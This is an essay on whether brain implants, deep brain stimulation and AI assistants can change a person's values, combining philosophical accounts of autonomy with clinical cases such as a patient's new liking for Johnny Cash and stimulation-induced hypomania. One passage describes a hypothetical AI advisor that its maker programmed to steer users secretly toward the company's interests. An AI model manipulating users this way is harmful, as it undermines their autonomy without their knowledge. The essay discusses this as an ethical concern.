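# Preserving human agency and values under AI cognitive augmentation

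## What is AI cognitive augmentation, and what could it change in a person?

Cognitive augmentation is the use of a device or software to extend a person's memory, attention, reasoning, communication or control beyond what that person could do without it. Bradford Smith relies on two forms of it. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerve cells that control voluntary movement, and he can no longer speak. A Neuralink brain implant lets him steer a computer cursor with his brain signals, and the AI chatbot Grok drafts replies for him to post online. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann quotes him as saying, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

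A friend once asked Smith for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. The software suggested several options, including a bouquet of carrots. Smith chose the carrots and was delighted, though the idea was not his own. The stakes were small, and nothing suggests that his values changed. But a tool that helps someone pursue their aims can also gradually change those aims, and the person may not have accepted the change or even noticed it. This could happen to any augmented person, meaning anyone whose everyday thinking or acting depends on such a device or software, whether or not it is inside the skull.

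Philosophers define the subject in different ways. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, reserve the word "enhancement" for technology that raises a person's functioning above normal or adds an ability that normal humans lack. A calculator arguably doesn't qualify, since it does the multiplication without changing the user's own arithmetic ability. They therefore add a wider category, intellectual augmentation, which includes the calculator. The wider category is more useful for studying values, because a tool can influence what people want without changing their abilities. It also helps to compare the augmented person with the same person without the device, rather than with a healthy norm. By that comparison, Smith counts as augmented, although his implant serves a medical purpose. Erler and Müller would call his case a therapeutic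 enhancement, because the implant restores his use of a computer by letting him control it by thought, which no healthy person can do.

### Three kinds of augmentation

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) acts on the brain directly, through electrodes that a surgeon places in a chosen region and wires to a battery-powered device in the chest. In Parkinson's disease the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure in the circuits that control movement. In a conventional system, a clinician sets the strength, width and frequency of the pulses, and the device delivers them day and night with no other input. Helen Bronte-Stewart, a Stanford neurologist, likens this to taking two blood pressure drugs without ever measuring the blood pressure (interview with Hannon, 2026, *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson’s*).

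Bronte-Stewart led the development of the alternative, adaptive DBS, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in February 2025. This closed-loop device reads brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response. The input is usually the strength of one brain rhythm, between 13 and 30 cycles a second, which tends to rise with the symptoms. Software converts that reading into a level of stimulation, which the device delivers as pulses. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing site, describes controllers that keep learning the right conversion for each patient. More than 100,000 people have received a DBS implant for Parkinson's, according to Breindl in *Deep brain stimulation from the shallows*, a figure that excludes people who have one for other conditions.

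A brain-computer interface (BCI) like Smith's works in the other direction, turning signals from the brain into commands or words. The fullest account of daily life with one comes from Casey Harrell, a former climate campaigner with ALS. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls the muscles used for speech. When Harrell tries to talk, a neural network converts the signals into a probability for each English speech sound every 80 milliseconds. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on how he sounded before the illness can read them aloud.

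Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed Harrell for nearly two years. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher in the room, at an average of 56 words a minute. When the team asked him to say sentences shown on a screen, the decoder reached more than 99% word accuracy. Ordinary conversation is harder, and there he rated 53.3% of his sentences as exactly right straight away, corrected another 12.9% and called 26.1% mostly right. Because the language model picks likely words, its mistakes can come out as fluent English. One sentence he marked as mostly correct reads "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". He can correct such sentences with his gaze or the cursor, so he controls the final wording when he makes the effort.

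Few people have an implant like this, though the number is rising fast. In November 2026 Neuralink reported more than 30 participants and said the FDA had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support a request for approval. The implant is still investigational, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. China is further along. In March 2026 its regulator approved NEO, the first invasive BCI to reach the market anywhere. NEO reads brain signals and drives an air-powered glove that lets people with spinal cord injuries in the neck grasp things. In July China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that a patient in Shanghai had become the first person to receive a commercially approved implant. By mid-November doctors had written 12 prescriptions.

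Around 120 people in China have now lived with an implanted BCI for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (科技区角, 2026) attributes the count to Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory, and cautions that it combines several teams' patients, most of whom are in trials. Such combined totals are not very reliable. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that study groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term follow-up is incomplete, just as the devices are moving from the laboratory into people's homes.

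AI assistants stay outside the body. They are built on large language models, which are software that learns from a vast body of text to produce more text. The input is whatever the user types or says, often together with earlier conversations, documents or access to an email account. The model composes a response piece by piece, such as an answer, a draft or some advice. Increasingly, assistants also take actions, such as sending a message or making a purchase. Erler and Müller used Siri and Alexa as examples of AI advisors and expected the range of such systems to widen. That range has since widened, and the same assistant may now help with a tax form, a quarrel and a medical worry. No one needs surgery or a prescription to use one, and users of assistants vastly outnumber people with implants of either kind.

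### What an implant can and cannot write

The BCIs that Smith, Harrell and the NEO patients use read only some of the brain's activity and write nothing into the brain. The MIT essay compares a speech decoder to a repaired wire between intention and action, since it picks up commands on their way to the muscles and not private thoughts. The comparison is fair for decoders in the motor cortex, but not for every decoder. The essay also mentions a brain-scanning experiment in which Jerry Tang and colleagues reconstructed language that people were hearing or only imagining. Those participants could disrupt the decoding by deliberately thinking of something else.

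Devices that write to the brain are much cruder than talk of mind control implies. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, the neural engineer Kozai (2026) compares electrical stimulation to putting a charge on the wires that run through every office in a building. Lights flicker and speakers crackle, so everyone notices a signal, but nobody can tell who sent it or what it means. When researchers stimulate the hand region of the cortex, people report buzzing at one electrode, tapping at the next and cold further along, and the researchers only learn which sensation they have produced by asking. In the visual region, each electrode produces a spot of light or darkness, and the spots do not combine into a face. Months of work can go into producing one buzz or smudge that fades within about a minute. Kozai estimates that a convincing artificial world would take millions of electrodes, which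 would not fit in the skull without displacing most of the brain.

This is strong evidence that today's stimulation cannot insert a specific thought or belief. Engineers cannot yet use it to produce the image of a face, even with a fairly good map of the relevant cortex, so implanting an opinion about taxation is a long way off. However, Kozai's examples all concern sensation, and stimulation can shift a person's values even if it inserts no specific belief, because mood, drive and restraint affect what seems worth doing. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, note that the movement circuits DBS targets run alongside circuits for emotion, motivation and inhibition, and that stimulation could spread from one to the other. The MIT essay goes further, citing adaptive DBS for depression, which already adjusts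 mood circuits in real time, and arguing that no practical obstacle separates steadying a mood from nudging a person. That seems too strong while every such device requires brain surgery and a clinical team to set it. Still, stimulation could feasibly shift mood or motivation in a coarse way.

AI assistants, by contrast, don't act directly on neurons, but they can present a specific idea in plain words whenever someone asks.

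### Traits, values and life story

"Changing a person" can mean several things, and studies of implants often measure only one of them. Wilt and colleagues organise the evidence with a three-layer model of personality from the psychologists Dan McAdams and Jennifer Pals. The base layer consists of dispositional traits, the broad tendencies that show up across situations: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The middle layer, characteristic adaptations, includes goals, values, social and moral attitudes, and ways of relating to other people. The top layer is narrative identity, the story by which someone connects their past, present and imagined future.

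Suppose a retired teacher has deep brain stimulation (DBS), her tremor fades, and she starts to enjoy parties. That is a change in a trait. She might also come to care less about her church and more about seeing the world, which would be a change in values. Or she might begin to tell her life story as divided into before and after the operation. Any of these changes could happen without the others. A questionnaire about extraversion would detect her new enjoyment of parties but not her change in values, which matters because most research on personality after DBS has measured traits.

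Within the middle layer, values differ from goals. A goal is something to achieve, such as a trip to Peru. Values are what a person considers important and uses to judge options, so they explain why Peru appealed more than a new kitchen. They also outlast passing wants. The teacher can want a cigarette every evening for a month and still value her health the whole time.

### Agency, autonomy and value drift

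Agency is the capacity to form intentions and act on them for one's own reasons. Harrell exercises it when he reads his daughter a book through the decoder, because the intention and the reasons are his even though a computer produces the speech. The sense of agency is only the feeling of causing an action, and it can differ from actual control. For example, a pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing may feel that she stopped the traffic when the light changes.

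Autonomy requires more than agency, because it means governing one's life by one's own values, free of manipulation and undue control. Erler and Müller describe an AI advisor whose maker has programmed it to steer users toward the company's interests. Suppose a man asks such an advisor for a pension plan that avoids weapons makers, and he signs up for the one that pays the company a commission. His agency is intact because he weighed reasons and acted on them. But his autonomy is diminished, because the company's interests shaped his choice without his knowledge.

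Value drift is a lasting change in a person's values, whatever its cause and whether or not it is welcome. It can happen without technology, as when a woman who lived for her career has a child and ten years later turns down promotions without regret. Most people would see nothing wrong with that, and a life without any drift would be an odd ideal. The worry about augmentation therefore concerns only changes that the person has not accepted as her own after informed reflection. Philosophers call this acceptance endorsement and have competing accounts of it.

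### Why the evidence comes from patients

Much of the evidence on whether a brain device can change what someone cares about comes from hospitals, because that is where patients receive implants. Clinicians have used deep brain stimulation (DBS) since the 1990s, and they can assess a patient before surgery, after it, and with the current switched off. There is no comparable evidence from healthy volunteers. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, treat implants for enhancement largely as a future possibility. Healthy people do wear headsets that pick up brain signals through the scalp. Some Chinese schools have tried them on pupils, although critics question how reliably such devices measure attention.

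Patients are imperfect stand-ins, first of all because they are ill. Wilt and colleagues report that Parkinson's disease itself is associated with low novelty-seeking and high caution, and that estimates of the share of patients who become apathetic range from 17% to 70%. Dopamine medication leads some patients to gamble or overspend, and apathy can follow when doctors cut the dose after successful DBS. So if a man loses interest in his old pursuits a year after the operation, the cause may be the stimulation, the disease, the lower dose or changes in his life. Illness also changes what risks people will accept. "When you have ALS, you have a different calculation of risk," Harrell writes in Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*.

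The other difficulty is that engineers built these devices as treatments, DBS to reduce tremor and speech BCIs to restore speech. A clinician can see whether the tremor has stopped, and when stimulation disturbs someone's mood, changing the settings usually corrects this quickly. A healthy person who wants more drive or sharper attention has no symptom by which anyone could judge when to stop, and the trait being changed is closely tied to what that person cares about. Users of AI assistants have no clinician. The clinical record is therefore better evidence of what a brain device can change than of how often healthy users would change in the same way.

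## When is a change of values a person's own?

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what makes a value someone's own, mostly using examples of drugs, hypnosis and brainwashing. A hypothetical patient, Marta, makes their answers easier to compare. She is a cautious bookkeeper of fifty who has never owned shares, and she has deep brain stimulation (DBS) for a tremor. In the weeks after a change in settings, she comes to love risk. She takes up motorcycle racing, puts half her savings into a friend's restaurant, and says her old life was timid. The example assumes that the stimulation caused this, although no engineer today could produce such a change on demand. The question is whether the love of risk is her own.

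### Wanting something and thinking it worthwhile

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked for the answer in people's desires about their own desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may also have a second-order desire to be rid of that desire. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

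Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts who share the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict fights it and always loses. Because he sides with his desire to abstain, he can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict has no view about which desire he should act on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will is not free, since he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it, but Frankfurt holds that he has made this will his own and takes the drug freely.

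Marta's love of risk is alien to her if she hates the pull of the racetrack and goes anyway, like the unwilling addict, and it is her own if she is glad of the pull, like the willing addict. Its origin makes no difference. In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and he concludes that both the addict and that person may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. By the same reasoning, a stranger who secretly turned up Marta's stimulator would share the blame for her bets, but the bets would still be her own.

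*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) asked why a second-order desire should have this authority. It is one more desire, and a person could care as little about which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton does about which of his cravings wins. Frankfurt had anticipated a regress to ever-higher orders of desire, and answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all of them and leaves no further question about which desire to endorse. Watson thought this arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to consider the higher orders.

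Watson's alternative separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing it. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would, when calm and honest with herself, say make for a good and defensible life. She acts freely to the extent that her values motivate her. On this view, Marta's racing is her own if she thinks it is worth doing, not merely if she craves it.

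Watson does not assume that the older attitude is the truer one. A man raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after he has stopped seeing any reason to stay married, and Watson counts that aversion as habit, not as a value. Marta's caution might also have been a habit, one she absorbed from anxious parents and never believed in. If so, the stimulation would have removed an obstacle to what she already valued.

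Watson also noticed that some desires "color" a person's evaluations for as long as they last, and that drink and drugs can do the same. The drinker regrets the night before once he is sober, which shows that the opinions he held while drunk were not his values. Marta has no such break from her stimulator, because it runs day and night. A doctor could switch it off, but her tremor would come back, and it isn't obvious that the times without stimulation would be her cool moments.

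### When the standpoint changes too

On Watson's account, a person's values together form the standpoint from which she judges everything else, so she can reject some of them only by relying on others. This is harmless if the stimulation has changed only Marta's appetite for risk, because she can still object to that change out of loyalty to her daughter or a wish for a quiet old age. But if it has also changed how much she cares about security and what she would call a wasted life, she judges her new appetite for risk by other new values, and approves of it because of them.

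Her approval proves little in that case, because she would probably give it whether or not the change suited her. Suppose, for illustration, that she would approve 95% of the time if the change fitted what she would accept on good reflection, and 90% of the time if it did not. Her approval then multiplies the odds that the change fits by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Her approval isn't evidence against the change either. A better questionnaire would not help if she answered it from the same altered standpoint.

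*Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) contrasts two cases. In the first, manipulators give Judith a powerful desire to punch her friend in the face but change nothing else in her mind. When she reflects, she may well disown the desire. The second case, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, concerns Paul, a selfish father who has endorsed his selfishness for years. While he sleeps, scientists erase the values that compete with good parenting and implant those of Pat, a devoted father who spent years making himself one. Paul wakes up wanting to borrow money for his daughter's college. He is surprised, thinks it over, wholeheartedly embraces his new values and takes out the loan. He and Pat are then alike in everything Frankfurt or Watson would examine. Most people still feel that Pat acts freely and Paul does not, and if they are right, the difference must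 lie in their pasts.

### How the value was acquired

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how it formed. He accepts that no one is self-made and asks how the person regards the process that formed her desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

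If a technician had shown the cautious Marta what the new settings were about to do, she would have resisted, so her new love of risk fails Christman's test. A slow change is harder to classify. By the second week, the Marta who is judging the process is already a little bolder than the original, and she minds the next step a little less. By the sixth week, she would no longer resist. Christman could reply that the stimulation inhibits self-reflection. But it may leave her able to reflect as well as ever and change only what she finds attractive when she reflects.

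Mele's own condition, which De Marco quotes from his 2019 version, is stricter about what counts as interference. It implies that a person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for the act, when four things are true:

1. For years his values ruled out even a desire to do this kind of thing.
2. He was responsible for having such values.
3. A very recent intervention, which bypassed his control over his own mind and to which he did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed them.
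4. He now cannot bring himself to do otherwise, or could do so only by drawing on other values that the intervention gave him.

Paul meets all four requirements of Mele's condition, but Marta probably does not. Though a cautious bookkeeper, she may once have envied a motorcyclist. Her change took weeks, and she consented to DBS, though not to this effect. However, Mele claims only that meeting the condition is enough to make an act unfree. Marta's failure to meet it doesn't show that her bets are free, so his condition doesn't settle the realistic version of the case.

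The narrowness is meant to exclude ordinary influences. De Marco considers a simpler rule, that no one acts freely on an attitude acquired by bypassing unless she arranged or agreed to it. Under that rule, many everyday decisions would be unfree, since a spike in blood sugar or an unexpected remark can influence a decision without passing through the person's judgement. Theorists therefore add a threshold, though they disagree about where it lies. Michael McKenna, for example, holds that bypassing undermines freedom only if the person cannot shed or weaken the attitude by the time she acts.

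Whether an influence acts directly on the brain also matters little. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* (2023) compares three ways of coming to believe that the Earth is flat. In the first, a speaker argues for it. In the second, electrodes in the auditory cortex make the listener hear the same argument. In the third, stimulation produces the belief without any argument. Only the third removes the chance to check the idea against one's other beliefs. A conversation with an AI assistant normally preserves that chance, though people may not use it well.

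### Upbringing, education and conversion

Childhood is a problem for any historical account. A small child has no settled values for her parents to override and little judgement for them to bypass, so a rule against bypassing judgement hardly applies to the deepest values. Christman's test does apply to them, but a woman from a strict household may look back on her upbringing and approve of it because of that upbringing. Christman saw this danger, and he rejects theories that require only coherence among a person's desires because someone could manipulate an entire life coherently. His remedy is the condition about self-reflection, which works well for a cult that punishes doubt but less well for a kind, devout home where doubt never came up.

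Even education can change a person's values partly by bypassing their judgement. A student who arrives at university bored by poetry and leaves loving it has read the poems and judged them for herself, but she was also influenced by a charismatic teacher, friends who quoted Auden, and exams. No one could say how much of that influence bypassed her judgement.

Conversion is the closest natural parallel to the case of Paul, whose values scientists changed overnight. Saul of Tarsus persecuted Christians until his conversion on the road to Damascus, which was sudden and contrary to everything he had stood for. A defender of historical accounts can say that Saul responded to what he took to be evidence, whereas someone implanted with a value did not adopt it in response to anything. But suppose a seizure produced the same vision in another man, who went on to live the same life. On a historical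 account, his faith would be less his own than Saul's because of an event in his brain that he could never detect. Some philosophers accept that result. Others take it as a reason to drop the requirement about a value's origin and ask how the person has engaged with it since.

*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how someone came by her values is largely irrelevant to moral responsibility. Mele still defends the opposite view. But the dispute is about blame, and a person can be blameworthy for an action without being autonomous in it. If Marta gambles away her daughter's college fund, her family may reasonably blame her and still think that someone wronged her by changing what she cares about.

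### Life stories and other people

Narrative accounts focus on how the person fits the change into her life. According to Goddard's *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the "Lens of Agency"* (2017), the philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that people constitute their identities by telling a story of their lives. She sets two constraints on that story. Under the articulation constraint, the teller must be able to explain how her actions flow from her own plans and motives. Under the reality constraint, the story must fit the basic facts. Schechtman thinks a value produced by deep brain stimulation (DBS) violates one or the other. Marta fails to explain her racing by her own motives if she credits the stimulator, and she gets the facts wrong if she credits herself.

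Françoise Baylis answers that consent to the treatment can serve as the missing explanation. Consent doesn't seem to be enough in Marta's case. She agreed to have her tremor treated, which explains how she came to love risk but gives her no reason to keep loving it. Baylis's larger point is that nobody writes such a story alone. It holds when other people accept it, a state she calls equilibrium. Marta's racing club may accept her new story immediately, while her husband may never accept it.

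However, other people can be unreliable judges of which values are a person's own. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) cites research showing that people tend to see the true self, their own or someone else's, as morally good. If the stimulation had made Marta generous, her husband might have said that the real Marta had finally emerged. If relatives help decide which values are hers, their judgment can depend on whether they like those values.

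Goddard proposes looking at autonomy competences, the skills of governing oneself, instead of asking whether identity is under threat. She takes the idea from Catriona Mackenzie and Mary Walker, who include imagination, critical reflection, and attitudes such as self-trust and self-respect. In Marta's case, this means asking whether she can imagine the restaurant failing, whether she hears her husband out, and whether she could still change her mind. DBS can damage such skills, but it can also restore them by relieving an illness. This is the most practical of the proposals, because a clinician can look for the skills without deciding which Marta is the real one. But Paul has all of these skills on the morning after his operation, even though the values he exercises them with are entirely implanted.

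### Approval before and approval after

Separating approval before the change from approval after it makes the theories easier to compare. In the table, "refused before" includes people who were never asked but would have refused if the change had been described to them accurately.

| | Approves after | Rejects after |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved before** | A timid man asks for stimulation to make him bolder, gets it, and is glad. | A timid man asks to be bolder, gets his wish, and misses the care he used to take. |
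| **Refused before** | Marta would have refused to become a lover of risk. Now she would not go back. | A man who despises gambling begins to gamble under stimulation and hates himself for it. |

The man who despises gambling is an easy case, since everyone agrees that the urge is not his own. Almost everyone also accepts the timid man's change as his own if he is glad of it, provided nobody manipulated him into asking for it. The one who misses his old carefulness chose autonomously and regrets the result, as people do after many choices. Marta's case is the hard one, because her earlier and later selves contradict each other with full conviction and the device created one of them.

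Derek Parfit made the strongest case for the earlier self in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her, and tells her to regard the man who begs as someone else. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks it would make sense for her to feel that this man cannot release her from a promise she made to the young one. Nobody tampered with the nobleman's values, so the example suggests that an earlier refusal carries some weight even when a person's values change through ordinary ageing. It can't be decisive, or people could never override at fifty what they had refused at twenty.

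L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have known beforehand and also change her core preferences. Her best-known example is becoming a vampire. All of a person's friends have done it and say they would never go back, but becoming vampires gave them tastes that make it easy to approve. If she refuses, she does so without knowing what she is turning down. On this view, Marta's refusal and her later delight are both poor guides. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. That question helps someone who is still deciding, but nobody asked Marta before her values changed.

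Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should value an option by a weighted average of the values her past, present and future selves would give it. Suppose, leaving past selves aside, that the cautious Marta rates a life of risk at 2 out of 10 and a quiet life at 8. If she changes, she will rate the life of risk at 9. If she doesn't, she will still rate the quiet life at 8. With weight *w* on her later self, changing scores 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w* and not changing scores 8, so on this view she is right to refuse the change unless *w* exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

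A weakness of this calculation is that a manufacturer could change the result by designing the device to make users more enthusiastic about their new lives. If the device led her to rate the new life at 10, for example, the threshold would fall to 75%. Pettigrew's method partly guards against this, since it allows less weight to be given to a later self who shares little psychologically with the present one.

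For Agnes Callard, whether a change of values is a person's own depends on how it came about. Her *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work toward a value they cannot yet fully appreciate, such as a student who takes a music class because she suspects she is missing something in the symphonies. The student knows her present reasons are inadequate and expects to understand the real ones later. When she comes to love the music, she is approving of a change she worked to bring about. Marta made no such effort, so the same words of approval from her carry less weight. Callard's account fits people who already half want the new value, but it leaves open what someone should do if she acquires it overnight.

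Mele has suggested a solution, which De Marco adapts to the case of Paul the father. A year after the operation, Paul still values his own happiness above all, because the scientists did not alter that value. He has learned that his children make him happiest, so he embraces the implanted values for the sake of one he already had. Marta might do something similar if the stimulation left her love for her daughter unaltered and she found that being bolder made her a better mother. Her approval would then have support that did not come from the device. This seems the most promising treatment of the hard case, but it depends on knowing which values the stimulation left unaltered. De Marco thinks no theorist of bypassing has yet fully solved cases in which implanted values guide the assessment of other implanted values.

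### Authenticity, and the reply that selves always change

Much of the literature on deep brain stimulation frames the problem as one of authenticity, or being true to oneself. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* reports that some patients have called the treatment "a second birth" and others have said they no longer feel like themselves, but that many show no noticeable effect. Philosophers have based many of their arguments on such patients' remarks. Of the 77 works covered by *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025), 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, and only two contained quantitative data.

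Baylis (2013), in *I Am Who I Am*, thinks the alarm about deep brain stimulation (DBS) and identity is confused. She argues that the claim that DBS threatens identity is false if it assumes a fixed self, because selves are always forming. It is misdirected if it blames the device for harm caused by other people's prejudice against disability. It is trivially true if any dramatic event in a life story counts as a threat, since divorce and bereavement would count too. She still objects when stimulation, rather than a person's intentions or beliefs, produces that person's actions, but she calls this a threat to agency rather than to identity.

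*Becoming more oneself?*, a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had deep brain stimulation (DBS), accepts that selves change and that authenticity doesn't require staying the same. But it argues that this doesn't settle whether a particular change is authentic, because electrical stimulation of the brain differs from ordinary life events. The study also objects that narrative and relational accounts give too little basis for questioning the story a person tells about herself. That objection applies directly to Marta, who tells a fluent story about having been timid and waking up. People always change, but that doesn't show that she would have accepted this change.

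Part of the disagreement is about terms. Researchers led by Frederic Gilbert had grouped personality, identity, autonomy, authenticity, agency and self under the acronym PIAAAS, and Pugh separates them. Numerical identity concerns whether someone is literally the same individual over time. On biological theories, Marta is plainly the same individual because she is the same living animal. On Parfit's psychological theory, she would become a different individual only if she lost more than half the memories, intentions, beliefs and desires that normally connect one day to the next, and DBS causes far less loss than that. DBS could, however, change her narrative identity.

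Authenticity has several meanings, and whether Marta's change is authentic depends on which one is used. Essentialists believe that a person discovers a true self, so they examine the content of a change. To them, her boldness is authentic if she was bold underneath all along. Existentialists believe that people create themselves, so they examine the process, and a change that she neither chose nor identified with would not be authentic. Pugh and his colleagues had earlier proposed a view that combines the two. They held that some features of a person's character are more or less fixed and that the person may choose which to bring forward, but that some stable values must persist for the choice to make sense. On that view, a radical change can be authentic, but a complete replacement of someone's values cannot.

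Pugh's most useful distinction for the study of value drift is between behavioural traits and what he calls the evaluative stance. A patient who deplores a new urge caused by stimulation has lost some control over his actions, but he can still judge whether relief from his tremor is worth living with the urge. If stimulation has changed the values he uses to make that judgement, it has changed the basis of every later decision about his treatment, including whether to leave the device on.

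## How can a brain implant change what a person wants?

Suppose a retired engineer with a brain stimulator starts buying antique clocks. Any of four changes could explain this, and his family would see the same behavior in each case. He may have developed a liking for clocks. His restraint may have weakened, so that he bids on clocks he always wanted before thinking about the price. His mood may have changed, making him so cheerful that every clock seems like a bargain. Or he may have come to believe that owning beautiful things matters more than leaving money to his children. Only the last is a change in his values, or in what Pugh calls the evaluative stance.

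### Loops through the basal ganglia

The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Signals leave an area of the cortex, enter the basal ganglia through a region called the striatum, and return to the cortex through the thalamus. *What can clinical disorders involving the basal ganglia tell us* (Chereau and Underwood, 2026) describes five such loops running in parallel and sorts them into three groups. The motor loops serve movement, the associative loops serve thought and planning, and the limbic loop serves emotion and motivation.

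In each loop, one pathway excites the loop's own area of cortex and another inhibits it. The subthalamic nucleus, the usual DBS target in Parkinson's disease, belongs to the inhibiting pathway. Parkinson's kills cells that supply dopamine. This leaves the motor loop too inhibited, so patients struggle to start a movement. High-frequency stimulation of the nucleus relieves the problem. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have called this effect a functional lesion, because the current disrupts the nucleus's normal signals without destroying the nucleus.

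In *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured the target, the subthalamic nucleus, at about 5 mm along the electrode's path. The electrode's four contacts, each 1.5 mm long and spaced 0.5 mm apart, spanned 7.5 mm. The motor area fills roughly the upper and outer two-thirds of the nucleus, and the associative and limbic areas share the rest. *Structural and Resting State Functional Connectivity of the Subthalamic Nucleus* attributes psychiatric side effects to current that spreads into the associative and limbic pathways, with drug withdrawal and earlier psychiatric vulnerability also playing a part.

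More accurate aim would help, but probably not completely, because the areas overlap. In *Functional anatomy of subthalamic nucleus stimulation in Parkinson disease* (2014), stimulation improved movement wherever in the nucleus it was applied, and stimulation of the upper part, where the motor area lies, also improved mood. The loops also have to communicate, since otherwise fear could not make a person run. Chereau and Underwood describe a chain of connections by which the limbic loop can influence the other two.

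### A new liking for Johnny Cash

The best-known case of a new preference after a brain implant comes from Amsterdam. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that belongs to the limbic loop and responds to rewards. His anxiety eased within six weeks. After six months, with behavioural therapy added, his disorder had gone from extremely severe to mild. He felt calm and assertive, and he began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

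Music had never mattered much to him, though for decades he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation, when he was 60, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he played almost nothing but Johnny Cash, and even after years he wasn't bored. He bought all the CDs and DVDs, and he felt like the hero of a film as he paced the room to the songs. But whenever the stimulator ran down or was accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash without meaning to and went back to his old favourites.

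Those interruptions are the strongest part of the case, because a taste that disappears and returns with the current is hard to attribute to chance, even though a man's taste may change at 60 for many other reasons. But the interruptions were accidents, not blinded tests, and they don't show how the current had its effect. Mantione and colleagues suggest that it altered how the reward circuit responds to rhythm and tone. They consider whether he had acquired a new obsession, but reject this because he enjoyed listening, didn't do it in response to anxiety, and wasn't distressed when something prevented it.

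Mantione and colleagues are less sure about another possibility, that the man became more confident and then found music that suited him. The times when the battery ran out can't settle this. If his anxiety came back then, his confidence may have gone too, and they don't describe his symptoms at those times.

The stimulator had been running for months before the patient happened to hear Johnny Cash on the radio. The electrodes seem to have changed what could move him, but they did not give him a liking for Cash in particular. That fits Kozai's point that today's stimulation cannot insert a specific idea. One patient can show that such a change is possible, but not how often it happens or who is prone to it.

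### Euphoria within a minute

The evidence on mood is much stronger. Chen and colleagues tested each electrode contact in turn a month after surgery, raising the voltage in small steps to a maximum of 3.5 volts. The patients had gone at least 12 hours without their dopamine drugs. The paper reports on 22 patients in whom the stimulation set off hypomania, an elated and overactive state milder than full mania, within a minute. Several patients burst into laughter. One man invited the doctors to a meal and showed them his ancient coin collection, and another showed them his share-trading records and ran upstairs to demonstrate that he could. A woman became agitated and violent.

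Doctors and carers noticed the change, but most of these patients had no insight into it. Only three described an inner urge to act out. When the doctors turned the stimulation off, the elation soon disappeared, while the improvement in movement lasted longer.

The current must have caused the euphoria, because neither Parkinson's disease nor a person's adjustment to recovery changes within a minute, and nobody altered the drugs between one contact and the next. It is less clear where the current acted. On average, the contacts that produced euphoria lay about 1 mm below the ones the doctors later chose for treatment, and in 13 of 24 cases they were the same contact. The team used scans to locate 12 of the contacts that produced euphoria. Only three touched the border of the limbic area, two were in the motor area, and four were outside the nucleus. In an earlier study of five patients, *Contact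 dependent reproducible hypomania induced by deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, nine of the ten contacts responsible were in the substantia nigra, a neighbouring structure.

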